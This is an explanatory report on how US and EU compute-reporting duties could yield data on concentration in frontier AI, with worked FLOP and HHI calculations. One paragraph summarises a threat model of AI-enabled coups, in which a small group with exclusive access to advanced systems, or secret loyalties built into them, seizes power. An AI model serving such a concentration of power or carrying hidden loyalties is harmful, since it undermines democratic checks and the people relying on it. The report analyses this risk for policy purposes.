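# Mandatory reporting of AI computing power and training runs as a source of data on concentration

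## What is reported, and what a measure of concentration needs

Compute reporting is a legal duty on AI developers, and sometimes on data centre owners, to tell a public authority about the computing power they use or possess. President Biden ordered such reporting in the United States in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union has had a similar duty since August 2025, and some American states, including California and New York, have passed laws that apply above a set amount of computing. Legislators wanted the information for safety and security, but a government that knows who is training the largest models, and on what machines, can also partly judge how far a handful of firms control the most capable AI.

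### Training runs and clusters

A modern AI model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Developers set them in a training run, in which thousands of chips process a large body of text or other data and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are roughly single additions or multiplications. The EU's threshold for its strictest class of model is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

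Operations per second measure the speed of a chip or a whole installation. Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, so it relates to operations per second as the distance a car has driven relates to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25.

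A computing cluster is a set of chips at one site, joined by networking fast enough for them to share a single task. The 2023 American order (Federal Register, 2023) set a provisional threshold for clusters. It applied to machines in one data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 320,000 A100s. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's general threshold for training runs. The cluster rule therefore covered sites that could finish a reportable run in about a month. But as Heim and Koessler note, the same machines can also run finished models for users, so a cluster report on its own shows capacity but not how it is used.

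### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, lets developers choose how to estimate training compute but describes two common methods. One needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to find the adjustments takes about four more. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore comes to

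6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is above the EU's threshold and well short of the 10^26 in the American order.

The formula holds for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Other models, called "mixtures of experts", send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, deals with this in its methods page, *Estimation*, by counting only the active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for any one token, and trains on the same 15 trillion tokens, its training compute is 4.5 × 10^24, under the EU's threshold. Putting the full trillion into the formula would give 9 × 10^25, twenty times too much.

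The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Chips lose a lot of time to memory limits and network delays, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at around 30 to 50 per cent. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 66 days, perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the same as the training run of the 405-billion-parameter model above. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation within Epoch AI's range could estimate anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 operations.

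Outside estimates can be less certain than that. Epoch AI gives even its "confident" entries a 90 per cent range of a factor of three either way. For its "speculative" entries, which include OpenAI's GPT-4, the factor is 31. The Commission expects a provider's own estimate to be accurate within 30 per cent. If firms do file figures that accurate, regulators will have much better data than researchers can reconstruct from outside, which is the main advantage of using filings.

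Neither formula specifies which computing counts towards a model's total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, called pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computing when they wrote. The Commission's rule also counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material that a model produces), but not exploratory research or tests of the finished model. Two developers who followed different rules could report different totals for identical work.

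### Concentration ratios and the HHI

Economists have two standard measures of concentration, both calculated from firms' shares. A concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few firms, often the top four. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms. It runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American competition authorities generally consider a market above 1,800 points highly concentrated.

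Suppose three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market. The two-firm ratio is 80 per cent, and the HHI is

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

If the leader now grows to 60 per cent and the runner-up falls to 20, the two-firm ratio is still 80 per cent but the HHI rises to 4,400. American officials gave this sensitivity as a reason for using the index in an older edition of their merger guidelines (section 1.5, *Concentration and Market Shares*). They said the index gives more weight to the largest firms and also reflects the firms outside the top four.

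For a given number of firms, the index is lowest when all are the same size. Five equal firms score 2,000, so if five developers file reports and an analyst treats them as the whole market, that market will count as "highly concentrated" however evenly matched the five are.

The choice of total matters even more than the choice of index. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic at least 1 million, and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. If the total includes only these three firms, their shares are roughly 50, 30 and 20 per cent, as in the example, and the HHI is about 3,800. But Epoch AI's main estimate of all the AI chips then operating in the world is 16 million H100-equivalents. The three firms together have about 21 per cent of that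 total and add fewer than 200 points to the index. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions, so anyone who quotes an HHI for "frontier AI" has to say which total it uses.

### Why concentration is a political matter

Competition authorities watch these figures because a dominant firm can raise prices or let quality decline. Concentration in AI also raises a political concern. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. People who take power illegitimately have so far needed the cooperation of many others, especially soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would weaken this check. The danger would be greatest if a few people had exclusive access to the strongest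 systems, or could build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else relied on. The argument depends on capabilities that may come late, or may spread too widely for any group to control them alone. A record of who controls how much computing power is one way to find out whether control is concentrated.

This concern changes what is worth measuring. Three developers competing hard on price might satisfy a competition authority and still be the only organisations with systems above a certain level of power. If a firm keeps its best model for internal use, it has no sales of that model, so market share does not capture it. Computing power is attractive as a measure because it exists before any sale, but it is only an input. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and Epoch AI cautions that the five developers it thinks have the most computing power do not necessarily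 have the best models.

### Five things a source of data must supply

To track concentration over time, a data source has to cover all the large actors, use a common unit, identify the owner or user, be updated regularly, and be at least partly public.

Leaving one firm out of the data inflates every other firm's share. If the 20 per cent firm in the example above is missing, the other two appear to hold 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, and the HHI is about 5,300 instead of 3,800. Analysts who want shares of the world's computing power also need figures for the many firms outside the frontier, or at least a good estimate of their total.

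Firms and laws measure computing power in different units, which makes the figures hard to compare. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The 2023 American order used operations per second for clusters and total operations for training runs. Epoch AI converts what it can into H100-equivalents, but to convert OpenAI's gigawatts it had to make assumptions about the company's mix of chips.

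It is harder to establish who owns a chip and who uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That deal moves computing power equal to close to half of xAI's total at the end of 2025 to a rival frontier developer, a change that would appear in a table of users but not in a table of owners.

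The date of a reported figure matters nearly as much as the amount, because capacity grows quickly. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If two firms of equal size both grew at this pace, but one reported its capacity in January and the other in December of the same year, the second would look about three times as large.

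The last requirement is publication. A regulator could usefully calculate shares in private, but researchers and voters cannot use or check unpublished figures. The Commission has committed to keeping the data it obtains through supervision confidential, to protect trade secrets and public security. An authority in that position might still publish a total or an index, provided that readers could not use it to work out any single firm's figures.

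### The duties in force

Nobody designed the reporting duties to meet these requirements. The 2023 American order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence. Besides training plans and clusters, it covered the security of model weights (the trained parameters) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The EU's duty serves to identify models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* ties to a model's reach and to possible harm to public health, safety, security and fundamental rights. Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Such a filter only has to establish whether a model is above the threshold, so it need not provide the amount of compute that a concentration ratio requires.

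The American federal reporting duty no longer exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the end of the 2023 order to 20 January 2025 and describes oversight under a 2026 order, number 14409, as voluntary. The 2026 order encourages developers to give the federal government access to new models 30 days before release and rules out any licensing requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The EU, by contrast, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

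| Place | Trigger | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 order | Training run above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data); cluster of 10^20 operations per second | Federal government, through the Department of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| United States, 2026 order | "Covered frontier models" | Federal government | In force, but voluntary |
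| European Union | Model above 10^25 operations | European Commission, through its AI Office | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California | Model above 10^26 operations, with further duties for developers above $500 million in annual revenue | California Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Model above 10^26 operations and developer above $500 million in annual revenue | Office within the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 |

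## The 2023 US order on training runs and computing clusters

Executive Order 14110 was the only compulsory scheme in the table above that required reports on computing clusters as well as models. A company had to report if it owned a large enough cluster, even if it had never trained a model. The Commerce Department sent its first questionnaire in January 2024, but had not yet turned the reporting requirements into a permanent regulation when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

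### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (published on govinfo) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days from 30 October 2023 to start requiring reports from AI developers and owners of computing clusters. Developers had to report if they were building, or intended to build, a "dual-use foundation model". That meant a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that could perform well at dangerous tasks such as designing weapons or attacking computer systems.

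These developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from intruders. They also had to report who owned each model's weights, who possessed them, and how those parties protected them. The owner and the possessor can differ, for instance when a cloud company stores a developer's model on its servers. The answers could therefore have shown which firms were able to run a model as well as which firm controlled it.

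The order also required developers to report the results of red-teaming, for which the National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to develop, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself.

Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to disclose only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. If the reports had been complete, officials could have listed the country's largest AI sites with the owner and size of each.

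The thresholds in the table above were interim, and the Secretary could replace them. They counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by training with whole numbers. The lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and a hundred Nvidia H100 chips could reach it in about a month. A university or small biotechnology firm could therefore have had to report, and anyone measuring concentration among frontier developers would have had to exclude such filings.

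### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

Biden could order all this without new legislation because of section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, allows the President to use regulations, subpoenas or other means to obtain information from any person for the purposes of the Act. In 2003 Congress added words that expressly cover studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company that can afford a large cluster, but the prison term might concern its executives.

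Before the government can use this power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already holds adequate data. Earlier presidents had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs American export controls and surveys industries that matter for defence.

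Because of this legal basis, the Bureau had to justify the reporting as a defence measure, which it did in a proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The Bureau argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software would want to build advanced models into their products, so the government needed to know how many American companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. It wanted this information to find out whether the government should stimulate development, and did not mention market power, but it would have needed much of the same information to study concentration.

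### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau issued its first survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, and answering was compulsory. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers now had to report on their most powerful systems and companies had to report large clusters. Officials presented the reporting as a safety measure. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quoted the White House adviser Ben Buchanan as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

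Later industry comments indicate some of the questionnaire's contents. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked the Bureau to revise questions about performance benchmarks, a "pause" in developing or deploying a model, and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA also mentioned that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on principles for calculating training compute after the survey went out. Companies that answered promptly therefore had no agreed industry method for calculating training compute, the most important figure for this report.

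The survey had another weakness as a source on concentration. The Bureau sent it to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use models. On that description, the survey would have missed any developer the Bureau had overlooked, as well as any company that owned a large cluster but only rented it out. To find such firms, the government needed a standing rule requiring them to identify themselves.

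### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed such a rule in September 2024 and, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the January survey as a pilot for it. The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

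On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have emailed the Bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, or almost two years.

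Each quarterly notice covered the next six months, so consecutive notices overlapped. A large run planned for September would fall within both a company's April notice, which covered the period to October, and its July notice, which covered the period to January. An analyst adding up the notices would have counted the run twice unless each run had its own identifier. The rule did not provide one, though the Bureau could have done so in its instructions to companies.

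The rule differed from the order in ways that would have affected any count. The order applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the rule applied to a *training run* above that amount. A developer might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold, but if the two stages were separate runs, neither would reach the rule's threshold. The Bureau defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but did not explain where one run ends and the next begins.

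For clusters, the Bureau raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and gave no reason. An installation linked at 200 gigabits per second would have counted under the order but not under the Bureau's rule, however many chips it had. The Bureau also dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Both texts covered machines that were "transitively connected", meaning that if A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three are part of the same cluster. Without the single-site condition, a company with several linked buildings could have had to report them as one cluster. This would have included some large installations that are missed when each building is counted separately, but two companies with similar campuses might have drawn the boundaries differently.

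### How many chips make a reportable cluster

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold came to

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips.

At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would reach the run threshold in the 29 days calculated earlier.

The number of chips depends on how the owner counts operations. Chips run faster when they use fewer bits for each number, and an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. It can double its speed again through "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications when half the weights in a model are zero. The most common step in AI computing is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, which some people count as one operation and others as two.

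The Bureau settled two of these points by excluding sparsity and counting a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. It did not specify a numerical precision. Its text referred only to operations "for AI training", and developers can train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

| How the owner counts | Peak speed of one H100 (operations per second) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 | Did the proposed rule allow it? |
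|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no sparsity | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | Yes |
| 8-bit, no sparsity | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | Not excluded |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | No |
| 16-bit, multiplication and addition counted as one | 0.5 × 10^15 | 200,000 | No |

The order had left these questions open, so its threshold could have meant anything from 25,000 to 200,000 H100s. The proposed rule narrowed the range to between 50,000 and 100,000, but whether a company with 70,000 chips had to report its cluster would still have depended on how it read the text.

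Because the order didn't specify a numerical precision, the reported sizes would also have been distorted. If two companies each own 100,000 H100s, and one counts operations at 16-bit precision and the other at 8-bit, they report 10^20 and 2 × 10^20 operations per second. They would seem to hold a third and two thirds of the total, and the HHI for the pair would be about 5,600 instead of 5,000. Officials could have prevented this by specifying a precision, or by asking for the number and type of chips and calculating the operations per second themselves.

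A developer could also have carried out a reportable training run on a cluster below the reporting threshold. A site with 25,000 H100s, too small to count under any reading of the proposed rule, reaches 10^26 operations in about 116 days at the same utilisation. No one would have had to report the cluster, even though the developer would have had to report the run. A company that spread its chips over several unlinked sites of this size could have left a very large number of them unreported.

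The threshold was low enough to cover the largest sites. xAI's Colossus 1 has about three times the computing power of a cluster at the threshold, measured at 16-bit precision. The register would also have been short. Epoch AI's world total of 16 million H100-equivalents would fill at most 160 clusters of 100,000 chips, and an American register would have included only some of them.

### How many firms would file, and what they objected to

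The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. The estimate gives almost no information about concentration, since 15 firms of equal size would have an HHI of 667 and a single firm would have one of 10,000. The Bureau published this range more than seven months after it had sent out a compulsory survey, and did not say whether it had used the answers.

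The Bureau also expected the companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on their reports, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) treated 333 hours as the maximum for one company, but it is the lowest average that the estimate allows, since five companies would have to spend 1,000 hours each. The Chamber still had a point about the burden. Its members expected the work to involve lawyers and the people who manage hardware, test models and forecast customer demand, and they thought the Bureau's figure was too low. SIIA agreed, as did CCIA, which represents large computer and internet companies, in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024).

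The Chamber therefore wanted annual reports, and the other two associations wanted reports once or twice a year, which would have made the data much less current. For a company growing as fast as OpenAI did in 2025, the latest quarterly figure is about 25 per cent too low by the time the next one falls due. A half-yearly figure would be 44 per cent too low and an annual one 68 per cent. Companies' shares would have been distorted less than totals, because all companies were to file on the same dates and any error common to all of them cancels out. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley that worries about AI catastrophes, disagreed with the associations. In its comment, MIRI (2024) called quarterly notices appropriate and anything less frequent than every six months insufficient, and asked for prompt extra notices when a company changed its plans.

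The Bureau would have collected better data if it had acted on some of the industry's complaints. CCIA and SIIA asked for one consistent way of calculating compute and recommended the Frontier Model Forum's principles. CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear. All three associations were unsure whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was still running.

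The order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster. The binding text of the proposed rule instead covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one, which describes an event, although the Bureau's introduction to the rule still referred to possession. If only new acquisitions counted, the quarterly notices would have left out existing clusters, and the Bureau would have had to work out their size for itself. Sales and closures would not have triggered a notice, so a running total would have kept counting clusters after their owners sold or closed them. MIRI suggested that companies also report any hardware they had sold or scrapped in the previous six months, and who had bought it.

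MIRI also noted that the rule left clusters out of the four topics that the Bureau's follow-up questions had to address, which were training, model weights, red-teaming, and other matters of safety or national security. The order had specifically required reporting of clusters' location and computing power. The Bureau could have asked about clusters anyway, because the list was not exhaustive. MIRI recommended adding them as a fifth topic, with an inventory of chips, data on large customers, and the split between training and running finished models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with AI risk, went further in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) and proposed a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the opposite objection in *Comments to the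 Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), arguing that compute thresholds were the wrong basis for reporting.

### Secrecy and its exception

CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber worried about leaks. SIIA thought email was unsuitable for such material, even with encrypted attachments, because anyone who broke into an inbox might find both the file and its password. The associations also wanted the Bureau to state that its files were exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

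The law already protected companies' survey responses well. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish or disclose survey information if the President considers it confidential or the company asks for confidentiality. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Companies do not need to ask, because the Bureau's regulations, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Confidential information*, automatically make every survey response confidential.

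The Act's one exception allows the President to release information after determining that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The President has delegated this decision to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the Bureau. Wanting to inform voters or help competition authorities is not enough on its own. An Under Secretary could argue that dependence on two or three AI companies is itself a defence problem, and the Bureau's reasons for collecting the data lend some support to this argument. But a single political appointee would have to make it and then publish trade secrets against the companies' wishes.

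It is less clear who inside the government could have seen the reports. Until 1992, the section had a paragraph on records collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War-era agency. That paragraph expressly allowed disclosure to Congress and to the Department of Justice, which enforces competition law. The current text has no list of permitted recipients.

The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes totals from its surveys. When it surveyed the space industry, it released data only in aggregated form and described the individual responses as exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Its survey on older types of computer chip made in China is a closer parallel to the AI survey. The Bureau sent out both in the same month and said at the time that the chip survey was also conducted under section 705. It published the results of the chip survey in December 2024.

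The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* contains a kind of concentration ratio. Among 97 companies that use such chips in their products, three large ones accounted for more than half of the older chips that the respondents had identified, and for 80 per cent of the estimated use of those from Chinese-owned factories. The report does not name the three, but the secrecy rule evidently did not stop the Bureau from publishing their combined share. A similar figure for AI would have covered at most 15 companies, however, so readers could have guessed much more easily which ones it described.

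### Revocation

The comment period for the AI rule closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, ending a duty to report that had lasted just under a year. His letter to the Speaker in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms the revocation.

The proposed rule never took effect. It would have added section 702.7 to the Bureau's survey regulations, but the version in Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 702* ends at section 702.6. The Bureau does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal either, since FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists the original proposal and nothing after it.

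No figures from the January survey appear to be public. The White House announcement, the Bureau's press release and the proposed rule give no results, not even the number of companies that answered, and the Bureau seems never to have issued a report like the one on Chinese chips. The Bureau may still have the answers on file, under the same secrecy rule.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets presidents survey industry while the act is in force and for two years afterwards, independently of Biden's order. Within that period, an administration could order a new survey of AI clusters without asking Congress. It would need to define the purpose again and show that the government did not already have the data.

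### How close this came to a census of clusters

The scheme had most of what a census of large American clusters needs. It applied to owners whether or not they trained models, had customers or earned revenue, and they had to report each cluster's computing power and location. The rule would have set common filing dates, and the Act supplied criminal penalties. The requirement covered any run or cluster above the thresholds, so officials did not first have to judge whether a model was dangerous.

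The rule's main gap in coverage was geographical. It would have covered the foreign branches of American companies, but its definition did not clearly include subsidiaries set up under another country's law, which are separate legal entities. An American firm might therefore have left out a large data centre abroad that it owned through a local company. The rule did not cover foreign developers with no presence in the United States. The Bureau could at best have calculated shares of large clusters under American control, and it would still have needed an outside estimate of the world total.

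Like any list of clusters, the register would also have shown capacity but not how it was used. The reports on training runs could have helped, but the rule did not require developers to name the cluster used for a run.

Rented computing power would have caused the most trouble. The rule did not define possession. If a cloud company and its tenant had both reported a cluster as theirs, the register would have counted it twice, and if only the owner had reported it, the register would have omitted the tenant. The order separately provided for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024. That rule would not have covered an American developer renting from an American cloud company. For Colossus 1, the register might have listed xAI but not its tenant, Anthropic.

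## What the EU requires providers of large models to notify

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires firms to notify the European Commission when they train a very large model for the European market, and to estimate how much computing the training takes. The Act covers only models, while the revoked American order also covered clusters. But the Act reaches further geographically, because developers anywhere, including California and China, have to notify the Commission if they offer their models in the EU.

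### From training plan to notification

The duties fall on the provider, the firm that places a model on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that commissions a model from another developer and then markets it is the provider. Filings therefore identify the firm that markets a model, which may not be the one that trained it. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

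The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only forecast the weather does not count, however large it is. Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test.

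Training the 405-billion-parameter model from the introduction takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as amended up to July 2026, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts. If this provider makes its estimate the day before a 66-day run, the notification is due by about day 14, and the run crosses the threshold on about day 18. The Commission should therefore know about the model before it crosses the threshold, and long before the provider can sell it.

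A provider whose estimate is below the threshold does not have to notify, but it must track the compute it uses. If later training takes the total above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify within two weeks.

The notification is short. It should state the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it. Because the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, a provider that reports 3.6 × 10^25 operations may have used anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25. An error of this size matters little for identifying large models but more for calculating shares. If two firms each train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, one could report 3.9 × 10^25 and the other 7.1 × 10^25 within the permitted error. The firms would then appear to hold 35 and 65 per cent of the total, and the HHI would be about 5,400 instead of 5,000.

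Companies release new versions of their models every few months, but the European Commission does not treat each one as a new model. According to its answers to common questions, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is the same model, whatever name it is sold under. Two products with different names may therefore share one notification, and outsiders often cannot tell when they do, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training. The guidelines also mention no duty to send a new figure if the provider trains a notified model further, so the total in the original notification can become too low.

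Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act, which delays some notifications. A version released today can still qualify for this delay if it is derived from such a model. Until the transition ends, the notifications to the Commission may leave out some models in use.

The threshold could also change, because the European Commission can amend it without a new law. In spring 2026, the Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the 10^25 figure as under review. If the Commission raises it, some firms will no longer have to notify new models, and the number of filers will fall even if the industry has not become more concentrated.

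### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risks, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data, so a provider that contests its classification may reveal much more than one that accepts it.

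A provider cannot use safety measures as an argument against the extra obligations. In the Commission's view, these measures can reduce a model's risks, but the provider still has to assess and manage those risks. The provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra obligations end, but the provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

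The Commission regards "the most advanced models" as a level of capability that changes over time. As the frontier advances, a new model just above 10^25 operations will have a better case for exemption. If the Commission grants many exemptions, the class will consist mainly of the leading models of the day; otherwise it will also include a growing number of middling ones. Anyone who counts the firms in the class from year to year would need to know about the exemption decisions as well as the models.

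### Designation by the Commission

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the provider. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria include how autonomously the model can act and how well it can use software tools.

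A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months, but it must give new reasons. Designation allows the Commission to include a highly capable model that falls below an automatic threshold because it took unusually little computing to train. However, the Commission has to find out about the model first, and the compute figure for a model designated for its capabilities may understate its importance.

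### Which computing counts

Under the guidelines, providers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses one model to write training text for another and keeps that text private, the computing used to write it counts towards the second model's total, even for text the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100, because it could not have selected the ten without the others.

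This rule can decide whether a provider has to notify. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all written by a larger model with 100 billion active parameters. Training the small model takes

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

The larger model only has to generate text, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

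2 × (10^11) × (10^13) = 2 × 10^24 operations.

The total of 3.2 × 10^24 operations is below the threshold. But if the developer generates 100 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, generating them takes 2 × 10^25 operations, and the small model's total rises to about 2.1 × 10^25. The provider would then have to report the model, even though its own training used only 6 per cent of that total.

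The computing that trained the larger model does not count towards the smaller one, even if the smaller one learned everything from it. Computing that produced publicly accessible synthetic data does not count either, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Read literally, this exclusion would let the developer in the example bring its total back below the threshold by publishing the text.

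Providers also do not count failed experiments, research that only teaches their staff how to train models better, or auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Two firms could therefore report the same figure even if one used half its computing power on experiments and the other used none.

The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, which avoids one problem of the American cluster threshold. Two providers that carry out the same number of operations should report the same total, even if one uses 8-bit numbers and the other uses 16-bit numbers.

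### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many firms adapt models that others have trained. The Commission considers such a firm the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant, which usually means that the modification took more than a third as much computing as the original training. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. A firm that exceeds it must itself notify the Commission, because the modified model also counts as one with systemic risk.

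If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier may therefore face a much lower limit if the original provider keeps that figure secret. The Commission believes few modifications are now large enough to meet the criterion, but it expects more in future.

The same computing could also be counted twice when one firm publishes a model and another trains it further, because the guidelines include the computing that trained the original weights in the new model's total. The second firm might instead report only the computing for its modification, since the guidelines require the amount that triggered the duty to notify. An analyst would have to check which figure the second firm had reported.

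### The technical documentation

Article 53 requires providers to prepare technical documentation for every general-purpose model, including those trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. The only exception is for free, open-source models without systemic risk. The documentation could be a much richer source than the notifications, but providers only have to send it if the AI Office asks for it.

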